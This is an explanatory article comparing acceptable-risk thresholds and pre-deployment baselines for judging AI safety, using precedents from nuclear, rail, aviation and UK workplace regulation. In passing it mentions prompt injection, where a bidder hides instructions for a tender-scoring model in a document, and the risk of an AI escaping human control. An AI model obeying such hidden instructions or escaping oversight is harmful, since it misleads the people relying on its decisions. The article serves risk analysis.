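# Acceptable-risk thresholds and pre-deployment baselines: two tests for judging deployed AI systems

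## Two tests for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough

An acceptable-risk threshold and a pre-deployment baseline are two standards for judging whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe enough to use. Evaluators who apply a threshold set the largest risk they will accept and check that the system stays within it. Evaluators who apply a baseline estimate the risk people faced before the system came into use, and accept the system only if it does not increase that risk, or increases it by no more than a small stated amount. Both standards are older than modern AI. Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits, and European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now use versions of both.

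### Risk, hazard and safety

The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. If a chatbot sometimes gives wrong medical advice, that advice is the hazard. The risk depends on how often people receive the advice, how many act on it and how badly it harms them. The residual risk is what remains with the developer's filters and warnings in place.

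In Guide 51, ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk, which the guide uses to mean the same as acceptable risk, is the level that people accept in a given context based on the current values of their society. A safe product may therefore still hurt someone. ISO/IEC consider the popular idea of safety as protection from all hazards a misunderstanding, and they advise drafters to avoid the word where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". They don't fix the tolerable level, which depends on social values, cost and what is technically achievable. Committees should review it when new technology or knowledge makes improvement affordable, so a product that was once safe can become unsafe without changing.

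ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk more broadly than Guide 51, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the Guide 51 meaning for frontier AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* because it centres on harm to people.

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, in numbers or words, for judging whether residual risk is acceptable. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs risk assessment for changes to railways, contains elements of both tests. It defines a "highly improbable" failure numerically, as one that happens at most once in a billion operating hours. It also allows assessors to judge a new system by comparing it with a "reference system", which has an acceptable safety record in use.

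### The tests in symbols

Let R0 be the risk before deployment and R1 the residual risk with the system in use. Let T be the limit, and let d be the margin by which the system may be worse than its baseline and still pass.

- Threshold test: R1 ≤ T
- Baseline test: R1 ≤ R0 + d

R1 is an absolute risk, a total that needs no comparison. The difference R1 − R0 is the marginal risk. The strict form of the baseline test requires a return to pre-deployment conditions, so its margin is zero and the test becomes R1 ≤ R0.

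All the quantities have to be in the same units, and the choice of units can change the result. Suppose an automated taxi service halves the number of injuries per kilometre but is so cheap that people travel three times as far. The total number of injuries then rises by half, so the service passes a strict baseline test on the rate but fails it on the total.

Once R0 and d have values, the baseline test looks like a threshold test with R0 + d as its limit, but the two limits are justified differently. To defend T, someone has to argue that a certain level of risk is acceptable in itself. To defend R0 + d, they appeal to the risk people already put up with, and that defence is only as good as the old situation was. The rail regulation deals with this by requiring that the reference system already have an acceptable level of safety. Without that condition, a new system can pass the baseline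 test by being as unsafe as an unsafe old one.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It separates "comparative" arguments, that a system is no worse than a reference, from "threshold-based" arguments, that its estimated residual risk is within bounds. For comparisons, it uses the non-inferiority test from statistics, Δ ≤ δ, which requires the measured difference to be no larger than a margin chosen beforehand, at a stated level of confidence.

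Evaluators seldom set the margin to zero, even when they want no added risk, because a system as safe as its baseline would then usually fail. With a zero margin and a requirement of 95% confidence that risk has not risen, a system exactly as risky as its baseline will pass only about one trial in twenty, however much data evaluators collect. To pass reliably, the system has to be safer than the baseline. A small positive margin allows an equally safe system to pass, but it sometimes also admits one that is slightly worse.

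Lee and colleagues try their method on a government pilot in which a language model replaces one of two human reviewers scoring tenders. In 200 synthetic cases, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-model pairs 2.8%. The marginal risk was therefore −0.2 percentage points, so the system passes the strict baseline test on the measured figures. But if the percentages are shares of cases, the difference is less than one of the 200 cases, which is better evidence that the risk stayed about the same than that it fell.

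Lee and colleagues also use a predefined limit of 5%. They write it as a margin, δ, but compare it with the 2.8% itself, so in practice it works as T. The difference matters because a true margin of five points would let inconsistency rise to 8%.

### Systems that replace a risk and systems that add one

R0 is fairly clear for an automated car because the car takes over from human drivers, who already crash on the same roads. Those drivers cause a good deal of harm, so an automated car can pass the baseline test even if its R1 is far from negligible.

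Other systems introduce a hazard that nobody faced before. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks by first quantifying the same attacks without AI. They point out that this step works differently for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, because that scenario has no baseline. R0 is then near zero, and the baseline test becomes R1 ≤ d. The margin d now acts as a limit on R1 itself, so whoever sets it must justify it the same way as T. If d is also zero, any system with some chance of causing the new harm fails.

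Misuse falls somewhere between the two. Criminals write malware without AI, so R0 is positive, and the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people perform the task with the system than with the comparison tools. But if a group could not mount an attack at all without help, R0 for that group is again close to zero.

Many AI systems reduce one risk and add another. A model that scores tenders removes some human inconsistency, but it also introduces the risk of prompt injection, in which a bidder hides instructions to the model inside a document. Those instructions would not affect a human reader. If the evaluator applies the strict test to each hazard separately, the system fails on prompt injection alone, but it might pass if the evaluator adds the hazards together, because a large gain in consistency could outweigh the new risk.

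European transport regulation takes the overall view. Its GAMAB principle, a French acronym for "globally at least as good", forbids a new system from being more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related rule, "globally at least equivalent", under which a reduction in one risk can offset an increase in another. This seems sensible when the same people bear both risks, but it is harder to defend when different people do, such as when a system protects its users from one injury but exposes bystanders to a new one.

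### What "before" can mean

The baseline test needs a state to compare against, and "before deployment" could mean more than one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several that AI developers use. The table adds what makes each one change.

| Comparison state | What R0 measures | What changes R0 |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier date | Risk in a named year, with the tools of that year | Nothing, apart from better historical data |
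| Today's world without the system | Risk people would face now if the developer withheld it | Any other new tool, law, threat or defence |
| Human performance | Errors or harm when people do the same task | Training, staffing and working conditions |
| The developer's previous model | Risk from the version that the new one succeeds | Each release by that developer |
| Competitors' models | Risk given what other firms already offer | Each release by any of those firms |

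An earlier date is a fixed baseline. Comparisons with other models are moving baselines, because the developer updates them as new releases appear.

A baseline taken from an earlier date is easy to confuse with one taken from today's world without the system, because the two are the same when nothing else has changed. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system for sorting emergency patients. In 2021, its staff overlooked 40 serious cases in every 10,000 patients. The hospital has since lost many of its nurses, and without the system it would now overlook 60. With the system, it overlooks 50. The system therefore fails a strict baseline test against 2021 but passes the same test against today's hospital without it.

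The 2021 baseline can also make the system look safer than it is. Suppose the hospital kept its nurses and acquired a better blood test, so that staff alone would now miss 30 cases, while staff using the AI system miss 35. The system now fails against the present baseline but passes against the 2021 one because of the better blood test.

A comparison with today's world without the system isolates the system's effect, which is normally what a deployment decision should depend on. But nobody can observe that world. The 2021 figure comes from the hospital's records, while "60 without the system" is an estimate, possibly the developer's. An earlier date is also better for judging whether patients are as safe as they used to be, whatever the cause.

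Developers do not always make clear which baseline they mean. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews their safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether the baseline excludes modern AI, as with the technology of 2023, or includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a model poses heightened marginal risk when it is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools, but does not specify whether those tools include other AI models. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparison with both existing tools and proprietary models, and notes that most current evaluations still do not do this systematically.

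Human performance is a less solid baseline than it might look, because novices and specialists produce very different values of R0, as do people with an hour and people with a week. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines in model evaluations need more rigour and transparency before they can support meaningful comparisons. Competitors' models are the most contentious baseline, because using them can let total risk rise. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths.

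### Why relative risk is often easier to estimate

Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence from which to calculate their absolute probability. Williams and colleagues therefore argue that comparisons can be meaningful even when the absolute figures are uncertain. Murray and colleagues treat risk as the product of three terms: how often a harmful sequence of events begins, the probability that it runs to completion, and the size of the resulting harm. If an AI system raises the probability of completion from 10% to 15% and leaves the other terms unchanged, risk rises by half. An evaluator can conclude that the system fails the strict baseline test without knowing how many attacks occur or how much harm they cause.

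The shortcut doesn't work if AI also attracts more attackers or increases the damage each one does, because the other terms then no longer cancel. A margin set in deaths or dollars also requires the absolute figures, because a 50% increase may mean five extra deaths or five thousand.

In *MARIA* (2025), Chen, Ma and colleagues at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, take the case for comparison further. Their proposal is for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI but have no ground truth, meaning no record of which decisions were correct. The truth may be unknowable, as when a defendant is held in jail and no one can observe what they would have done on bail. It may emerge years later, as when an approved supplier turns out to be fraudulent, or take too much expert time to establish. An organisation may also choose not to collect it, for instance because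 it does not want to track its own reviewers' accuracy.

Chen and colleagues define marginal risk as R_new − R_baseline, where R is a list of separate risks, among them safety, security, fairness and privacy. The baseline can be people alone, a prior system or no system. Since they cannot measure R directly, they compare the old and new processes on three kinds of substitute:

- Predictability: whether a system gives stable answers when an evaluator repeats or rephrases the input.
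- Capability: benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and similar measures.
- Interaction dominance: how systems fare against each other in automatically scored games, such as attempts to persuade an opponent.

One system ranks above another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If neither ranks above the other, the evaluator calls them incomparable and says which further tests might show which is better.

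These measures are easy to compute but only loosely related to harm. For example, a reviewer that gives the same wrong score ten times out of ten is perfectly predictable. Capability is a more problematic measure, because Chen and colleagues count it as a sign of better performance but also assume that uncontrolled capability brings more potential for harm.

Their case study covers only the first two of the method's four phases. It looks at an organisation where two people score each application and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. When a language model replaced one reviewer, scores stayed stable over ten repetitions and reviewing became faster. But the human and the model agreed less often than two humans did, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues later reported for their synthetic tenders. There were also mild signs of an advantage for large vendors. If the chosen dimensions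 include both speed and agreement, the ranking rule cannot rank the two arrangements against each other.

The proposal also assumes that the human process carries a tolerable level of risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that organisations often accept such processes because the processes have not yet failed badly or because nothing better exists. If R0 is high and no one has measured it, a system can match it and still do a lot of damage. The proposal's second assumption is that the AI brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. This sets aside much of the difficulty with systems that add a hazard.

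Chen and colleagues think absolute thresholds are rarely workable in practice. Work by Murray and colleagues suggests that this is too strong, at least for cyberattacks. They combine historical rates, benchmark results and expert judgement to estimate a range of annual losses in dollars, which a regulator could compare with a limit. But a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work by people who know both AI and the field in question, and such people are scarce.

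## How a number for acceptable risk is derived

A threshold test needs a value for T, the largest risk that evaluators will accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) looked at how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries set their limits, and found three main methods. Some reviewed the risks that people already accept, a few weighed costs against benefits, and most appear to have copied a limit from another industry or country. Copying may explain why so many regulators set the same limit on a person's yearly risk of death, one in a million. The copied limits come from a few older arguments, most of which start from risks that already existed.

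### Inferring a limit from behaviour

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from people's behavior. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, hunting, driving and flying, and compared them with the money people spent on or gained from each activity. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose as from those they can't avoid, and that the risk they accept rises with about the cube of the benefit. His method assumes that society has already found acceptable levels of risk by trial and error, so the analyst only has to measure them.

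Starr used similar reasoning in 1981, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was looking for a safety goal for reactors. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), he proposed an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 per person per year because people normally accept about that much risk from routine living.

But people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to judge how safe each ought to be. They recruited the participants through the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high. Their ratings of risk had little relation to their ratings of benefit, but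 they would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. Their judgements also depended on qualities such as how familiar a hazard was and how much they dreaded it.

Seventy-six people from one civic organisation cannot represent a whole country. But if most people want existing risks to be lower, a limit inferred from behaviour will be too lenient for them, and so will the baseline test.

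### The British limits and the duty to go below them

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. For workers, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. A risk in between is tolerable only if the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE first developed this approach for nuclear power stations and later extended it to other industries.

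HSE justifies its lowest figure, one in a million a year, by comparing it with other risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, so the extra risk is a ten-thousandth of that. People also accept risks of about this size from gas and electricity, and electricity prevents many more deaths than it causes.

The upper limit for workers, 1 in 1,000, is instead the risk HSE thought a large group of workers could just tolerate for much of a working life. HSE set the public's limit ten times lower. HSE acknowledge that these limits came from the activities that are hardest to control and from international agreements, and that they rarely make a difference. In 1999–2000 the death rate in British farming, forestry and related work was 1 in 12,984, about a thirteenth of the workers' limit, and in services it was 1 in 388,565.

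In practice, the ALARP duty determines most of what an employer must do. The employer has to start with established good practice, whatever the estimated risk. After that, the employer must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a machine guard would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 50 workers over 20 years. On average, it would prevent 0.1 deaths. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit is worth £100,000. An employer could probably refuse to spend £5 million on the guard, but could not refuse merely because it cost £120,000.

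ALARP therefore adds a condition to the threshold test. A factory at half the permitted risk still fails if a cheap measure would make it safer. The condition is somewhat vague, because somebody has to decide when the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Koessler and colleagues note that critics also say the principle is too cautious and holds back innovation.

HSE combines a ceiling on risk with a cost-benefit test because neither is sufficient alone. The cost-benefit test doesn't limit the risk one person may have to bear. A ceiling protects everyone equally, but it tends to rest on worst-case assumptions and can lead to spending out of proportion to the benefit. HSE also considered requiring the best available technology everywhere, and noted that furniture makers would then need the same clean rooms as drug factories.

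The acceptable number also depends on the cost of refusal. When a council asks about new housing near a chemical plant, HSE normally advises against it if the yearly risk of death to a hypothetical resident exceeds 10 in a million, a limit ten times stricter than the general ceiling for the public. The limit is stricter because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, whereas making an existing site safer can be expensive. An unreleased AI model is arguably more like the unbuilt houses than the existing site.

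### Limits calculated from existing deaths

Two other methods take T directly from death statistics. Minimum endogenous mortality comes from German engineering practice and entered the European railway standard EN 50126. The calculation starts with the age group that has the lowest natural death rate, which in developed countries is children aged roughly 5 to 15. In the standard, their rate is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new technical system may add no more than a small fraction of this rate, usually 5%, which gives a limit of 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

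Engineers use the lowest rate as the reference because a risk that is small compared with it is even smaller compared with everyone else's rate. Each system's limit is set at 5% of the reference rate on the assumption that one person may encounter about 20 technical systems. If all 20 reached their limits, together they would add as much risk as the reference rate itself, so the method is less cautious than "5% of the minimum" suggests.

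The American nuclear goals also use a fraction, but a much smaller one. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to state more clearly how safe reactors had to be. Its advisory committee produced trial figures in 1980, and the NRC adopted a final policy in 1986. The policy has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
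- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The NRC puts the risk of accidental death in the United States at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first objective, 0.1% of that risk, comes to 5 in 10 million. The NRC reasoned that at 0.1% the people living near a plant would have no special cause for concern. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. The NRC also said that a plant above 0.1% would not necessarily pose a significant additional risk, which suggests that it chose the figure more as a level that would reassure people than as the point where harm begins. The policy "was not a regulation", although it influenced later decisions about which safety improvements to require.

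Both methods are baseline tests in another form. Let B be the yearly risk of death that people already face from the reference causes, k the permitted fraction, and r the risk that the new system adds. The rule is:

r ≤ kB

Adding B to both sides gives:

B + r ≤ B + kB

The left side is the total risk with the system in use, and the right side is the risk beforehand plus a margin. This is the baseline test, R1 ≤ R0 + d, with R0 = B and d = kB. The value of k is 5% in minimum endogenous mortality and 0.1% in the US goals.

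This still differs from comparing a new train with an old one, because a reactor does nothing to prevent car crashes or drownings. It can only add to B, and its designer gets no credit for any danger the reactor replaces. The NRC addressed replacement in a separate, non-numerical goal that the risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity. Its advisers had tried to quantify this in 1980. They took an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed the lowest figure, 10, as the ceiling for delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant, with a target of 2.

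A limit calculated this way also changes when its baseline changes, even if the technology stays the same. If drug overdoses increase the number of accidental deaths, the first US objective becomes looser, and a reactor could become more dangerous and still meet it. If medicine lowers the death rate among children, the limit based on minimum endogenous mortality becomes stricter.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

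A limit on individual risk does not account for whether people die separately or together. If each of a million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, an average of one person dies per year. The average would be the same if there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that all of them died at once.

Engineers draw a frequency-severity curve, usually called an F-N curve. For each number of deaths N, it shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The limit is a line on the same graph, and a site fails if its curve rises above the line. HSE bases its line on a single point, which makes an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

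HSE took that point from Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed studies of the danger to people nearby, and after some improvements, ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE used this political decision about one place as the reference for other major industrial sites. It cautions that the reference may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a stadium crush.

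Other authorities have set very different limits. Spouge and Skjong (2015) collected them for the European Maritime Safety Agency in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*. The table shows the results of four of the authorities' formulas for accidents of two sizes.

| Activity | Highest tolerable yearly frequency | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous goods, UK | 0.1/N | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
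| Industrial sites, Hong Kong | 0.001/N | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a million years |
| Industrial sites, Flanders | 0.01/N² | Once in a million years | Once in 100 million years |
| Industrial sites, Netherlands | 0.001/N² | Once in 10 million years | Once in a billion years |

If the formula divides by the number of deaths, N, an accident with ten times the deaths has to be ten times rarer. Dividing by N² makes it a hundred times rarer, which builds in an aversion to catastrophe. It is doubtful that the public shares that aversion. Spouge and Skjong cite a survey in which people did not want extra weight on accidents with many deaths once the researchers removed other factors, such as blame and lack of control.

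These curves are also stricter for large ships than for small ones, because a large ship can drown more people. Owners could satisfy the rule by replacing a large ship with several small ones, even if more people died overall. When Dutch authorities applied their industrial line to Schiphol airport, the airport's risk greatly exceeded it. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the line was wrong for an airport, since the benefits to society differ, and recommend treating such curves as guidelines. This is a fair reading, but it gives regulators little basis for judging an industry whose benefits are in dispute.

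### A choice of tests in European rail

EU Regulation 402/2013 lets a railway company that proposes a significant change choose among three ways to show that a hazard is acceptable:

1. The company can apply a recognised code of practice. If the code covers the hazard and the company follows it, the regulation treats the risk as acceptable.
2. It can compare the change with a similar reference system. The older system must have a proven safety record, must still qualify for approval today, and must have similar functions and operating conditions.
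3. It can estimate the risk explicitly and compare the result with a criterion.

The second option comes from the French GAMAB principle. Spouge and Skjong point out that the principle aims at steady improvement, but the result depends on which systems the company picks for comparison. The EU condition about present-day approval prevents a company from choosing a system that regulators would now reject.

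For the third option, later amendments added design targets for technical equipment. If a failure could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths, the target is the "highly improbable" rate of once in a billion hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but could kill at least one, the target is once in 10 million hours. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (2017) explains how to use these targets.

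The same signalling system could therefore pass by comparison or by calculation, and the company decides which. The independent assessor may check the work but may not impose a different option. The regulation is based on the assumption that the three routes lead to roughly the same level of safety. That seems reasonable for railways, which have long accident records and designs that change slowly. A frontier AI developer would find all three harder to use, because codes of practice are new, reference systems are few, and estimates are uncertain.

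### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly avoided putting numbers on acceptable harm. Their safety policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, for example when a model can give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold would specify the acceptable likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a model must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the likelihood that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

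Proponents of risk thresholds consider them better in principle than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds can be stated in deaths or dollars, which are comparable across hazards, so a company can be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological attacks. A company that sets capability thresholds by intuition may accept far more danger in one field than in another. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the estimate is acceptable.

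AI risk is hard to measure because there have been few large incidents to learn from, and because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about likely attackers. A firm limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an attack into stages and having different assessors estimate each, so that no assessor controls the total.

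They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first choose a limit on harm, then model how a capability could lead to that harm and find the level of capability at which the estimated risk crosses the limit. Day-to-day decisions would rely on capability tests, which are much less uncertain than risk estimates. Even then, the risk threshold should only inform the decision, because the risk estimate may be wrong.

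Nuclear regulators do something similar, because they cannot test a reactor by counting cancers it has not yet caused. In 1987, the NRC's advisers proposed a series of more practical objectives: a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million reactor-years, and a core melt less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Engineers can assess pumps, valves and containment buildings against targets like these. This approach works only if the models that link a core melt to deaths are sound. A limit on an AI system's test score likewise depends on a sound model linking that score to an attack.

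The nuclear precedent is weakest for deliberate misuse, which is one of the main concerns about frontier AI. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, and said it would keep them very low by other means.

Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a threshold that limits the increase in risk. Setting that limit requires estimating the baseline first, so the threshold is a baseline test with a margin. They want the margin in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

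In Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues respond with recommendations in eight areas, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. They advise aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with a safety margin for errors in the estimates. They too rely on comparison, telling companies to use a suitable base case to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk. That makes their thresholds easier to apply than a limit expressed in deaths, but someone still has to decide how large an increase must be to count as substantial.

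*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds safeguards to the calculation. It starts with a risk tolerance for society, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That figure is only an illustration, and it is much less strict than the figures from aviation. The framework then pairs each danger signal, such as a score on hacking tasks, with a minimum performance for the safeguards. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the score and the safeguards determines the third. If the developer cannot make the safeguards good enough, development has to stop.

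### What AI risk models can estimate so far

Researchers have put numbers to this procedure, mostly for cyberattacks. The method of Murray and colleagues produces a range of yearly losses in dollars. A companion study by Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies it to nine types of attack. The researchers divided each attack into steps and estimated how a model with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they strike, their chance of success and the damage. Some estimates came from human experts and others from language models playing the part of experts. A simulation then combined the estimates repeatedly to produce a range of possible results.

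In the risk models, AI helps attackers in several ways, and the most important one differs between types of attack. This finding is useful for choosing safeguards, but it is weaker support for a limit, because estimating real-world success from a benchmark score still requires judgement, and language models that stand in for experts may share blind spots. Benchmarks also become less informative once AI models solve nearly every task, because scores stop rising even if the danger keeps growing.

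Estimates of cybercrime risk can start from a history of attacks and losses. Biological attacks have much less history, and loss of control of an AI system has none. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was still no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI.

### A worked example: one model's share

Suppose a country of 60 million people decides that frontier AI may add no more than one in a million to anyone's yearly risk of death. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow the procedure that Koessler et al. and Campos et al. describe.

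1. If everyone faces the full permitted risk, the limit is 60 deaths a year. The regulator holds back 10 of these for models that do not exist yet, which leaves 50.
2. It assigns a fifth of the remainder, 10 deaths, to cyberattacks on hospitals and other essential services. The other 40 cover all other hazards.
3. There are ten frontier models on the market. Each gets an equal share, so the limit for one model is 1 death a year from such attacks.
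4. Analysts expect people to use this model in 10 attempted attacks a year, and expect a successful attack to kill 20 people on average. Each percentage point that the model adds to the chance of success therefore costs 10 × 0.01 × 20 = 2 lives a year.
5. The model may raise the chance of success by at most half a percentage point. Experts estimate which score on a set of hacking tasks corresponds to that increase, and the score becomes the capability threshold.

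A more capable model might raise the chance of success by five percentage points. It could still stay within its share if safeguards stopped nine out of ten attackers from getting any help. For simplicity, the example assumes that the model does not attract new attackers, whose attacks would also use up part of the share.

The average can also hide the risk of a disaster. A model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people has an expected toll of one death a year, so it would pass. But that chance is ten times what the UK line for dangerous goods allows for 1,000 deaths, and a million times what the Dutch industrial line allows. A regulator that wants to limit catastrophes would need a second limit.

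### How much depends on the reference

The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, and a regulator could defend several others. The table repeats the calculation with four limits. In each case, the regulator holds back a sixth of the total for future models, as in the example, and the other assumptions stay the same.

| Source of the limit | Yearly risk per person | Deaths a year among 60 million | Permitted rise in attack success for one model |
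|---|---|---|---|
| HSE ceiling for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 50 percentage points |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 1 in 100,000 | 600 | 5 percentage points |
| HSE broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 60 | 0.5 percentage points |
| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths | 5 in 10 million | 30 | 0.25 percentage points |

The most lenient threshold in the table is 200 times the strictest. A model could pass the most lenient one, at the top, even if it turned hopeless attackers into fairly successful ones. To apply the strictest, at the bottom, experts would need to detect a change of a quarter of a percentage point, which is probably beyond any current method.

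The US goal covers people within a mile of a plant, and HSE's ceiling is meant for the few who are most exposed. Regulators did not design these limits for a danger that reaches an entire country, which is an argument against using the lenient figures for AI but doesn't settle which of the others is right. Choosing a figure would at some point require weighing costs and benefits, apart from moral objections to letting anyone impose such a risk at all. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this weighing will be easy. Shipping regulators borrowed their ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and measured the benefit by company revenue, but much of the value of AI, such as scientific discovery, might never appear in a developer's revenue.

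### Dividing a limit among developers

Step 3 of the example gave each model an equal share, and there is no agreed reason to do that. Other industries have also had to divide limits, but their task was easier because they were dividing the risk of a single launch or plant, and one operator was responsible for all of it. For rocket launches, US regulators used to allow 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later set a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which kept the total about the same but let operators trade one hazard against another. The NRC's advisers supported a rule that no single issue should take up more than about 10% of a safety objective.

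Nuclear regulators can also give each plant its own full risk allowance, because most people do not live near several plants. Frontier models, however, reach the same people at the same time. If ten developers were each allowed a risk of one in a million, the population could face a total risk of ten in a million.

Each way of splitting the total has a problem. Equal shares would give a model with a thousand users the same allowance as one with a billion, and a company could double its allowance by releasing the same system under two names. Shares proportional to use would avoid that but would reward companies for growing. If early developers take the whole allowance, later ones have nothing left, however safe their models are. British advisers on dangerous goods faced a similar problem with ports. They scaled one of their criteria to the tonnage shipped, as a rough measure of each port's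 value to society, but AI has no obvious equivalent.

Growth in use makes the division harder. European rail policy holds the accident rate steady, so total deaths may rise with traffic. European air traffic control aims to keep the number of accidents from rising, so each flight has to become safer as traffic grows. A yearly limit on deaths from AI works like the aviation rule, because the permitted risk per use halves if use doubles. A limit per hour of operation, which the EU uses for automated driving, stays the same as use grows.

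The shares may not add up to the total. An attacker who cannot get help from one model can try another, or use one to plan and a second to write code. Removing one model might change nothing in the first case and prevent the whole attack in the second, so there is no single correct way to assign the deaths. Koessler and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline also matters. If developers may include their competitors' expected releases in the baseline, each company can justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

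## The dispute over imposing any added risk

Dividing a limit among developers makes sense only if they may expose people to some added risk, and philosophers disagree about when anyone may do that. As Koessler and colleagues point out, every rule for accepting risk reflects an ethical view, though organisations rarely state it. A threshold test leans utilitarian because it gives more weight to outcomes and general welfare than to individual liberties. A strict baseline test, which allows no added risk, suits people who put the individual first.

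### Consent, distribution and compensation

People put at risk by a new technology have usually not agreed to the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks to jump a drawbridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would say no. Häggström contrasts the driver, who asks first, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked few if any of the eight billion people whom a rogue AI might kill.

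The usual reply is that requiring every individual's consent would stop almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that any citizen could then veto anyone else's driving in her town, and citizens would block each other. Häggström accepts this and asks for collective, democratic consent instead, because medical consent includes a right to opt out that nobody can offer to a whole population. Collective consent protects individuals less, since a majority can vote to expose a minority to the risk.

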